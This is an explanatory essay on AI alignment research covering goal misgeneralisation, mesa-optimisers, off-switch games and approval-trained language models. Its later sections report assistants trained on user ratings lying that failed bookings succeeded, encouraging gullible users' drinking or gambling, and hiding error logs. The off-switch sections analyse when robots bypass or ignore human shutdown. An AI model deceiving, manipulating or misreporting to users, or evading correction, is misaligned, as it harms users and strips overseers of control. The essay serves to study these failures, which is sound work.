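Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects. It could have dithered, or preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

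P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. The scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of cases. That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some whose training mazes contained a second, worthless object, and excludes pairs where the agent's preference was less than 10 percentage points. The choices were therefore fairly consistent, and a list of 24 numbers describes most of what an agent will go for. This consistency is better evidence that an agent has preferences than a single striking failure would be.

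Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the most influence and black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. For an agent trained on red crosses, the reward fit "go to crosses" and "go to red things" equally well, but the agent strongly preferred crosses. The agent trained on red diamonds, however, strongly preferred red things, and diamonds had little effect on its choices. The same reward and network design therefore led to different kinds of goal, depending on how readily the network picked up each feature.

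Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end, though neither had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more but acquired only a weak preference for crosses. Reversing the order of two such goals could considerably change the agent's final preferences.

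### Predicting a goal from the training history

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young propose latent policy gradients, a method that replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

An object's features form a list φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and zeros elsewhere. The hidden numbers form a list w. A table S, which is the same for all agents, specifies how strongly each hidden number affects each feature. The value of an object is then

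v = φ · S w,

and the predicted probability that the agent reaches it when it is alone in the maze is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The simulated training adjusts w in small steps to increase

J = p + τ h(p).

Here h(p) is the entropy of p, which is largest when p is one half. The constant τ therefore controls how far from perfect the agent remains. The steps stop making progress when the goal object's value reaches 1/τ. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced.

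Every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, which depends only on the goal object. If w starts at zero, training on an object with features φ gives another object with features φ′ the value

v′ = (1/τ) · (φ′ · S Sᵀ φ) / (φ · S Sᵀ φ).

The product S Sᵀ measures how similarly the network treats two objects. The more similar an object is to the training goal, the more the agent will value it. Brown and Young's fitted numbers give τ = 0.698, so an agent trained on red crosses values a red cross at 1.43. The formula gives 0.90 for a blue cross and 0.42 for a red diamond, so the agent should favour the blue cross over the red diamond.

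The formula also explains the effects of training order. Training on red crosses changes w only in the direction for red crosses, so most of an earlier preference for blue diamonds survives. If an agent has already trained on red diamonds, a red cross starts with a value of 0.60 because it is red, and training adds only another 0.83 before there is nothing left to gain. The cross shape ends up with a value of 0.36, compared with 0.97 without the earlier training. (Both calculations assume that w starts at zero and that training runs until it stops making progress. The fitted model starts slightly below zero and takes a limited number of steps.) Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

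Brown and Young fitted 57 constants, shared by all 298 agents, and measured how far the predicted choices were from the observed ones. The error for agents left out of the fitting was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, with an error of 0.207. A version that used both stages but left out their order had an error of 0.155, so order evidently accounts for little of the overall variation, though it makes a large difference in some cases. When the constants were fitted only to agents trained on one object, the method still predicted the choices of agents trained on two much better than chance, with an error of 0.185 compared with 0.378.

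The model correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 88% of the time on the data used to fit it, or 79% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Predictions this accurate would be very useful to someone deciding whether to release an assistant. But the researchers already knew that colour and shape mattered, and nobody has a list of the relevant features for a house-building game, and certainly not for conversation. The study also used only one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and ran each course of training once.

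### What counts as a policy's goal

The scores summarise behaviour, and the test that Shah and colleagues use is also about behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what might go on inside a network. It describes the training algorithm as an optimiser, called the base optimiser, because the algorithm searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The network it finds usually isn't an optimiser. An image classifier, for instance, is optimised for accuracy, but it doesn't generally search for anything when it labels a photograph.

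A network could learn to run a search of its own, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the best by some internal standard. Hubinger and co-authors call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its standard may differ from the training reward, and safety properties of the base optimiser may not transfer to it. Inner alignment is their term for the problem of what objective a mesa-optimiser will have and how to align it.

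In this stricter sense, a policy has its own goal only if it contains both a search over options and a standard for judging them. The CoinRun agent may have neither and could be a collection of habits that move it to the right. Shah and colleagues count a mesa-optimiser with the wrong standard as one type of goal misgeneralisation, but a collection of habits can also qualify. The difference would probably matter in very unfamiliar surroundings, where habits are likely to fail but a network that searches may find new ways to reach the wrong target.

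People wrote AssistanceZero's search program, but the network learned the predictions that guide it. The assistant builds about as well without the search, so the network itself evidently learned to choose actions that help build houses. We don't know whether it does anything like searching internally.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects to another common assumption, that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. If eating pizza earned reward in training, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner expects that trained agents won't primarily value reward in this way, because reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action,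 and that computation may be about pizza.

Critics of the essay replied that its title conflates what the training algorithm optimises with what the resulting policy aims at. The algorithm does optimise reward, whatever the policy aims at, and an agent that plans with an explicit reward function arguably aims at reward as well. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* draws a related distinction, between states an agent tries to bring about and measures of its success, and applies it to Turner's claim. If an agent stops learning at deployment, reward can be its success metric during training without being a state that the deployed agent tries to bring about.

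Turner added a note in 2023 that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. It therefore applies to the PPO assistants in Minecraft and to Brown and Young's agents, but not directly to AssistanceZero, which plans with predicted rewards. Turner's test would be hard to carry out in Minecraft anyway, because the only way to raise the score is to make correct changes to the house.

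Turner's argument weakens the fear that an assistant will care only about its score. It also weakens an argument for trusting AssistanceZero, that it must aim at the true blueprint because its reward was computed from that blueprint. If reward only shapes the network, a correct reward is evidence about which behaviour training strengthened. Finding out which goal that behaviour serves requires testing the assistant in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions.

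### What the Minecraft assistant might have learned

Shah and colleagues warn that a learned goal may depend on features that never varied in training. The Minecraft game has several. The blueprint is always a house, it never changes during a game, and the simulated human never minds who places the blocks. At least four goals would serve an assistant well under these conditions:

- **The human's blueprint.** The assistant tries to bring about the structure that the user has in mind.
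- **The most typical house that fits.** It completes whatever is on the site to make the likeliest house.
- **The human's pattern.** It continues what the user has been doing, such as extending a wall or clearing a row.
- **Avoiding removals.** It adds blocks that the user won't take away again. (Avoiding removals alone would be easiest for an assistant that never builds, and AssistanceZero does build.)

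The table compares them in four situations. In the second, the user has put up four walls, decides she would prefer an open porch and starts taking down the front wall. In the third, she lays a flat deck for a bridge. In the fourth, she wants the house in the blueprint but would like to build it herself, so she removes every block the assistant places, whether it is right or wrong. The author constructed the table, and its entries are predictions based on reasoning, not experimental results.

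| Candidate goal | Ordinary house | Change of mind | Bridge | User who wants to build alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human's blueprint | Fills in walls and roof | Helps take down the front wall | Extends the deck | Keeps building, and tries other cells |
| The most typical house that fits | Fills in walls and roof | Puts the front wall back | Adds walls around the deck | Keeps building the likeliest house |
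| The human's pattern | Extends the user's walls and rows | Removes blocks, perhaps beyond the front wall | Extends the deck, perhaps too far | Extends whatever she built last |
| Avoiding removals | Places the blocks it is surest of | Stops building near the front wall | Adds little until the design is clear | Stops building |

The goals hardly differ in the first column, and for the first two goals this is almost unavoidable. An assistant that can't see the blueprint has to use the houses it knows to judge which blocks are probably right, so trying to build the blueprint means building what is most typical, given what is already there. The two goals would differ mainly when the assistant acts to find out more, such as by placing one pane of glass and waiting.

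All the published tests with AssistanceZero belong in this column, since even the unseen test houses came from the same collection as the training houses. The most impressive behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues report doesn't settle the question either. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the human breaks a single block at the top, and the assistant breaks the others. An assistant that aims at the blueprint would do this because it has learned the right height, and one that aims at a typical house would do it because walls are usually level. An assistant that continues the human's pattern would break more blocks of the same kind, and one that tries to avoid removals by the human might take down the rest first.

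Another of their examples does count against a simple version of the third goal. The assistant works out the structure of the roof and completes it while the human is building another part of the house. A policy that only continued from the human's last block would have kept building near the human. But "pattern" could mean something broader than the last block, and the learned goal may also be a mixture of goals. Brown and Young's agents valued several features at once, and the agent that collected too many shields still collected some apples.

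The column for the user who wants to build alone shows a different problem, which would be a specification failure. An assistant that has learned exactly the goal its designers intended still does the wrong thing, because the reward formula omits the pleasure of building. Only the assistant that avoids removals leaves this user alone, and it does so because of a goal that nobody intended.

The assistant's behavior is harder to interpret when the user changes her mind. The blueprint stays the same throughout every training game, so an assistant that plays a best response to the simulated human treats a finished wall as lasting evidence that the human wants one. When the user starts taking the wall down, this assistant weighs the removals against everything she built before, and it may put a few blocks back until the removals outweigh the earlier evidence. An observer could easily mistake this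 for a preference for typical houses.

The bridge shows the same difficulty more clearly. Suppose the assistant puts walls around the deck. It might be aiming to build a typical house whatever the user wants, or it might be trying to build what she wants but believe that she must want a house, because it has only encountered houses. Watching it build more may not settle which. With AssistanceZero, a researcher could also look at the blueprint that the network predicts at each step. If the network predicts a bare deck and the assistant adds walls anyway, something other than the predicted blueprint is guiding it. If the network predicts a house, a mistaken belief about what she wants is at least partly responsible. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code and models, so anyone with a suitable computer could try this, but no published results appear to do so.

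## Whether the trained network keeps its uncertainty and accepts correction

A robot that plays an assistance game well starts out unsure what the human wants and becomes surer by watching her. Much of the safety case for these games depends on this uncertainty, because a robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to let her correct it. Rohin Shah, who has worked on both assistance games and goal misgeneralisation, argues that with deep learning we can't assume the trained network works this way.

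When people write a planning program by hand, they can make it use a probability distribution over possible rewards. In deep learning, people write the training program, which searches through possible weights for a network that scores well. The intelligent part is the network, which is in effect a program that the search found. For the safety argument to apply, this learned program would itself have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce that uncertainty by observing them. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason about what the human wants. People can't write the right kind of reasoning into the learned program, because they don't write that program themselves.

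In the block game with rows and towers, two different programs can earn the full score. One calculates the probability of "row" after the human's move and picks the block with the higher expected reward. The other is a table with two entries, "right after right" and "up after up". If the human puts a block to the right and then knocks it down, which never happened in training, the first program can count this as evidence against a row, but the table has no entry for it.

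Shah still considers assistance games a very good framework because they state mathematically what we would like an AI system to do, which is useful even if it doesn't show how to build one. He would be keen on more work in this area if he expected the most capable systems to come from explicit planning or search. An assistant with correct assumptions about rewards and human behaviour might refuse to let somebody turn it off, but he doesn't object to that, just as good parents don't act on an angry toddler's wish that they were dead. His more practical concern is that such assistants need explicit probability distributions over very complicated rewards, and researchers lack good methods for that. A slightly wrong assumption about how behaviour reflects wishes might also lead to a disastrous reward, although he isn't sure of this because there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to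 be murdered.

### What happens without memory or without search

AssistanceZero is a useful test of Shah's argument because it combines a hand-written search with a learned network. One of the network's four heads predicts the blueprint, so the system has an explicit but simplified distribution over goals.

The training loss also favours accurate uncertainty. Suppose that, across training situations that look the same to the network, a cell should hold stone 60% of the time and air otherwise. If the network predicts stone with probability p, its average loss on that cell is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At p = 0.99 it is 1.85, so training penalises overconfidence. The PPO assistants trained only on reward had no such term. However, the prediction term encourages accurate probabilities only in the kinds of games that occur in training, and it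 does not govern how the assistant uses its predictions.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran two experiments, each with its own baseline, that bear on how the assistant chooses its actions. In one, they trained a version of the network without the recurrent layers that serve as its memory. In the other, they switched off the finished assistant's search, so that the policy head chose every action directly.

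| Assistant | House completed by the pair | Human's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory comparison: complete | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% |
| Memory comparison: no memory | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% |
| Search comparison: complete | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Search comparison: no search in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Without memory, the assistant gives no detectable help. The −0.6% is well within its margin of error of about five points. We would expect this if the assistant gathers evidence about the blueprint over time. The version without memory still sees every block on the site and which player last changed each cell, but it has no record of the order of events or of anything it worked out earlier.

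However, the memory needn't contain a belief about the blueprint, because an assistant that continues the human's pattern also benefits from remembering which wall she has been working on. Removing the memory also reduced the network from eight layers to six, so it may have trained badly for a reason unrelated to memory. The experiment therefore shows that the successful assistant had recurrent memory and that a similar network without it failed, but not what the memory stores.

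Switching off the search makes no measurable difference, which seems to support Shah. All four heads read the same shared layers, and the policy head doesn't take the predicted blueprint as an input. With the search off, deleting the blueprint head therefore wouldn't change the assistant's actions, and no code the researchers wrote averages rewards over possible blueprints. The learned program alone determines the actions, and we don't know how.

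But the policy head learned by copying a search that calculated those averages, and the shared layers it reads also learned to predict blueprints. It may have absorbed the results of the search, as a chess player who has analysed an opening for years can play it well without calculating. The policy head might use a belief about the blueprint that the shared layers represent, or it might follow many rules that usually lead to the same moves. Equal scores on ordinary houses are consistent with either. The experiment shows only that the assistant doesn't need to run the explicit search when the assistant is in use.

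A more direct test would be to find the internal activity that represents some fact, alter it, and check whether the network acts as if the fact had changed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers who study the inside of networks use this method. For AssistanceZero, they could look for the activity that represents "stone belongs in this cell", change it to "air", and see whether the policy head stops placing stone there. If the policy head kept placing stone, its choices would not depend on the belief the researchers had found.

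Designers may have reason to keep the search on. The search uses the predicted blueprint to score each action, so the prediction affects the assistant's choices by design. This influence is limited, because in tests the search was short and relied heavily on the policy head's suggestions. Still, keeping the search doesn't make the assistant worse at building, and it leaves one step of the decision that people can understand.

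### Why knowing the user's goal isn't enough

Perhaps a capable assistant must have learned what its user wants, since it couldn't help her otherwise. Richens and colleagues prove a related result about agents in general. Suppose an agent follows instructions, such as to reach one state and then another, and succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent on every instruction up to a certain length. Then anyone who knows how it would respond to different instructions can estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, meaning an estimate of these probabilities.

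The method offers the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot arm picks up a block in 70% of its attempts and can't control an attempt once it begins. A researcher tells the robot to make 100 attempts, but first to press one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, its goal is to succeed at most k times. If it presses the right button, its goal is to succeed more than k times. A competent robot presses right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. It switches at around 70, so the researcher can infer the success rate from its choices without looking inside it.

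If the agent can handle instructions with up to n sub-goals, and its success rate falls short of the best possible one by at most a fraction δ, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.7, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.05. The agent needs no world model if it only pursues immediate results, because Richens and colleagues also construct an agent that is optimal for those whatever the true probabilities are. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and that see only part of their surroundings.

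An assistant's environment includes its user, so an assistant versatile enough to meet the theorem's conditions would probably contain a model of the user's behavior. The theorem doesn't apply directly to AssistanceZero, which takes no instructions and has only had one kind of task. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

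The theorem also takes the agent's goal as given. An observer who knows the goal and the policy can work out the world model, but the same world model can serve many goals. A car dealer who knows that a customer wants a small, cheap car also knows which arguments might sell her a large one. In Minecraft, an assistant that only tries to avoid having its blocks removed needs to predict the blueprint just as well as one that tries to build it. Accurate predictions of what the user wants are therefore evidence that the assistant knows what she wants, but we need other evidence that it uses that knowledge to help her.

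### Why an uncertain robot would leave its off switch alone

Almost any goal gives a robot a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to examine when uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. The robot is considering a single action, such as demolishing an old shed. The action's value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it.

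The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, for an expected reward of E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. If she is perfectly rational, she stops the action whenever U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. This must also be true on average:

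E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

Suppose demolishing the shed is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot believes with probability 0.6 that it is worth +10. Acting at once has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will prevent the bad outcome. If the robot's belief in +10 rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. Waiting is still better, but its advantage has fallen from 4 to 0.1.

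The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning hit the switch at random, a robot that survived would have learned nothing about the shed, so waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching itself off. A robot that models its user's interruptions as random will likewise see no benefit in waiting for her decision. AssistanceZero's search partly avoids this mistake because it updates the predicted blueprint after each imagined human move.

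### When waiting stops paying

People make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision about the shed with probability e, whichever decision would be right, and let p be the robot's belief that the demolition is worth +10. Waiting is then worth

10 · [p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e] = 10(p − e),

while acting is still worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better than acting only if p is below 1 − e. With e = 0.05 and p = 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4, so the incentive reverses. The robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than its own best guess.

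A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person's attempt to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But by the same calculation, a robot that is 99% sure of something false would also ignore an adult who is right 95% of the time.

A robot that learns will also tend to become more certain. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.6 that demolishing the shed is a good idea, asks, and gets approval from a human who errs 5% of the time. Approval is 19 times as likely if the demolition is a good idea as if it is a bad one, so the robot's belief rises to 0.966. If it faces the same decision again, acting is worth 9.3 and waiting 9.2, so one approval has removed its reason to ask. Shah accepts that an assistant may eventually act as if it had one fixed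 reward. He argues that it would have every reason to learn a great deal first, and should then have the right reward unless its assumptions were wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more detailed model of human error, in which people rarely get important decisions wrong but may get trivial ones wrong almost half the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

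Δ = σ² · E[dπ/dU] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the robot act, so dπ/dU measures how strongly her decision responds to the stakes, U. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The robot therefore has most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and her decisions track her interests closely. If her decisions don't respond to U, waiting brings only the loss.

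Later work changes some of these assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that human error is noise of a particular form, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate U from it. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain, and even then it may not. A network that gives confident estimates regardless of the evidence would therefore be a poor choice for this model. AssistanceZero's blueprint predictor had a similar weakness when it overfitted to recent houses.

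Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences and varied how much uncertainty its designer builds in. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from. A Minecraft player has thousands of possible actions, so a very uncertain assistant may hardly build anything, as happened with the PPO assistants.

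Asking can also carry a penalty. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on human feedback carrying no penalty. In the shed example with a belief of 0.6 and a perfectly rational human, the robot gains 4 points by waiting, so it would rather act if the penalty for using her attention is more than 4 points.

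### When the robot considers the wrong goals

The calculation so far assumes that the robot has considered that it might be wrong. Suppose again that the user wants an arch, but the robot has only considered rows and towers. It is about to place a block worth +10 if the user wants a row or a tower and −10 if the user wants an arch. Since it hasn't considered arches, it assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the block being good.

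Suppose a robot is certain of its goal and a person presses its off switch. The robot assumes that she makes mistakes 5% of the time, and it can only explain the press as a mistake, so it stays certain. If someone restarts it and she presses the switch four more times, five mistakes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 3 million under its model, but it has no other goal to consider. It will bypass her if it can. Carey's shutdown scenarios depend on the same kind of error in the robot's model.

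More observation doesn't necessarily help. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a robot that follows a person's orders but may depart from them when it estimates that another action would be better. It must sometimes do so to achieve more than the person's orders alone would. But if its model leaves out something the person cares about, it continues indefinitely to take worse actions with some positive probability.

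This suggests that a trained assistant could lose its uncertainty without any change in its goal. If AssistanceZero's network gives almost no probability to a bare deck, someone building a bridge may need to remove many walls before the prediction changes. Her corrections deter the assistant about equally whether a designer left bridges out of a list or the network learned to ignore them.

### When the robot has seen something the human hasn't

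Even with the right set of goals and a rational human, an optimal robot may have a reason not to wait. Garber and colleagues show this with a game in which the two players have different information. A human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code for the job, which is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the robot knows which. If nobody runs the code, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is:

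| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks before running the code. The human then can't learn from the question which code the robot has. She should refuse with version 1.0, since running the code would give an average reward of −1, and agree with version 2.0, where the average is +2. Overall, this gives an average of 1 point per game.

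The robot can do better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The old code then earns +3 or −1, an average of 1. When the robot asks, the human can infer that the code is new, so she agrees only if she has version 2.0, which earns an average of 2.5. The pair averages 1.75 points per game. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal way to play. The robot bypasses a perfectly rational human because this serves her well on average, but in a quarter of games it runs code that she would have stopped if she had known about it.

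When the human sees everything the robot sees, some optimal pair of policies has the robot always wait, whereas a robot that sees everything the human sees never needs to wait. Garber and colleagues found games in which giving the human more information, or the robot less, makes the robot defer less. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, she can safely make every decision, but adding a channel that carries only part of that information sometimes makes the robot defer less. A coding assistant that has read far more of a program than its user could easily be in this position.

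One response is to reward deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the robot a separate score of +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off, with enough weight to override the rest of its objective, including usefulness. In a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, the optimal robot then waits whenever it can, whether it or the human has more information. In the file-deletion game, waiting loses some of the 1.75 points unless the robot can tell the human which code it has.

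Nayebi also proves a limit on how often the robot fails when it has learned these scores imperfectly. For the one-round game, the limit holds only if the learned total is close to the right one in every possible situation and the robot's policy is nearly optimal. He describes the remaining problem as an ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation. Goal misgeneralisation is part of that problem, so a separate score for deference gives designers a better training target but does not ensure that the network learns it.

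### What the Minecraft assistant learned about correction

Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study saw their assistant respond to correction. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often broke several others that were also wrong. This went beyond obedience, because they hadn't told it which other blocks to remove. However, as with the wall built too high, several learned goals would produce the same behaviour.

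The game directly rewards the assistant for accepting correction. The assistant earns a point for every wrong block it removes, and mistakes are common enough to give it plenty of practice. A policy that ignored corrections would lose points in many games, so we can expect training to deal with that fault better than with a rare one.

The game doesn't reward asking for permission. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block is right, and the user always removes wrong blocks at the next step. Placing a right block earns a point. Placing a wrong one loses a point, and the user's correction earns it back, discounted to 0.95. On average, placing the block at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.58. If the assistant could ask first and get a perfectly reliable answer one step later, it would earn 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. (Both figures leave out the value of the user's time.) Building first and letting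 the user remove mistakes is slightly better whenever the assistant is more than 50% sure. That may be acceptable with toy blocks, but someone having a real shed built would want the robot to ask first.

The game also has no off switch. The user can undo the assistant's work but can't stop it. Researchers can close the program, but nothing the assistant does in the game affects whether they can. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore neither trained the assistant to accept shutdown nor tested whether it would. The assistant responds well to a broken block, but that doesn't show how it would respond to someone trying to shut it down.

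Adding an off switch to the game would raise a training problem. The recordings used to build the simulated human contain no shutdowns, so the designers would have to decide when she presses the switch. If she presses it in one game out of 1,000 and the assistant loses 20 points for ignoring her, an assistant that always ignores her loses only 0.02 points per game on average. Making her press it more often at random wouldn't help, because a press would then carry no information about her wishes, and the assistant's best response would be to disable the switch if possible. The designers would instead need many games in which the assistant ought to stop and the simulated human can tell that it should.

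## What language-model assistants learn from approval and from judged tasks

Developers of chat assistants often train on approval because they can't check answers directly against what a user wants, whereas the training program in Minecraft could compare every block with a blueprint. Paid raters compare answers, or users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and training makes the well-received answers more likely.

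Approval training uses the human's verdict as the reward. In an assistance game, a verdict is a human action that may be evidence about θ but carries no reward itself. If an assistant falsely tells a user that her flight is booked and she clicks thumbs up, approval training rewards the false claim even though she has no ticket.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat RLHF as a special case of an assistance problem, in which the human can only say which of two outcomes she prefers and the program infers a reward function from her choices. The inference relies on her choices reflecting what really happened. If she missed something important, the inferred reward can be wrong, and an assistant trained on it can learn to exploit the error.

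### Training on thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when developers train directly on users' ratings. Companies have good reasons to do this, since the ratings are free and pleasing users is good for business. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

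- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a habit such as gambling or drinking, and wants to give in to it.
- A user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user asks whether to try something risky for the first time.
- A user asks a question about a political topic.

Another language model wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations. A model playing the user then rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the program treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. It adjusted the assistant to favour the well-rated replies, then collected new conversations with the updated assistant.

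The assistant already had safety training and at first behaved well except in some conversations about risky choices. Within a few rounds, it encouraged users in therapy conversations to drink or gamble. When bookings failed, it claimed they had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. When users asked about risky choices, it left out the drawbacks, and in political conversations it agreed with whatever view the user seemed to hold. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

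These are specification failures, because the training reward was the user's rating and the assistant became good at earning high ratings. A true shared reward would have removed the incentive to lie about bookings. The therapy conversations are harder to settle, because a man who says he wants to keep smoking, and who will later wish he had stopped, gives conflicting evidence about θ. A shared reward discourages the chatbot from encouraging his smoking only if θ represents what he would want on reflection. The definition of an assistance game does not specify this, so the designer has to choose.

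Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation was unrealistic in some respects. For instance, the booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky option had a good experience. The researchers didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiment shows that approval training can produce this behaviour but not how often it does.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people probably wouldn't approve of a therapist who encouraged them to drink, so the researchers also trained the therapy chatbot with a mixed population of users. Some had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rated encouragement highly. The others were independent and preferred sensible advice.

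Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. They illustrate this with two users whose descriptions differ only in their character traits. The chatbot learned to identify easily influenced users even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

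An example with invented ratings shows why this raises the average rating. Suppose 2% of users are easily influenced and rate sensible advice 4 and encouragement 9, while the rest rate sensible advice 7 and encouragement 2. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice averages 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 4 = 6.94. One that encourages everyone averages 2.14. One that encourages only the easily influenced users and gives the rest sensible advice averages 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04, the highest average possible with these ratings.

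The advantage over sensible advice is only 0.1 of a point. Training still picked it up, although it can miss a gain this small, just as it can miss an assistant's failure on rare waterside houses. The way the program picks its examples may explain this. The top 6.25% of conversations count as thumbs up. If easily influenced users give the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could all fall in that group and make up almost a third of it.

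Standard tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. The researchers ran benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Even models trained only with easily influenced users often scored about the same as before training. When such users made up 2% of the training users, there was no difference.

The obvious remedies did not work well either. Mixing in ordinary safety-training examples, up to 75% of the data, barely changed the therapy chatbot's behaviour, though it improved its benchmark scores. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

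### Raters who see only part of what happened

A user doesn't have to be gullible to reward a false report about a booking, because she can't see the error. Lang and colleagues analyse this situation mathematically. Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true total reward. The rater sees only some observations, o(s), and forms a belief B about what might have produced them. She therefore judges the outcome by

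G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′),

the average reward over everything that she thinks may have happened. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs, apart from a constant. It then trains the assistant to maximise how good its work looks.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −3. A failure is worth −4 if the assistant has suppressed the error messages, because the fault then takes longer to find. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and an attempt succeeds half the time. (The numbers are invented.)

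An assistant that leaves the error messages on earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 1 on average, and the rater calculates the same average because the log shows her everything. An assistant that suppresses them earns only 0.5. But when its installation fails, the log is empty, and the rater may think that the assistant skipped this step. If she gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.25, she values the empty log at −1. She then estimates that the assistant earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 on average. Training on her ratings therefore favours suppression, as it would for any probability below 0.75.

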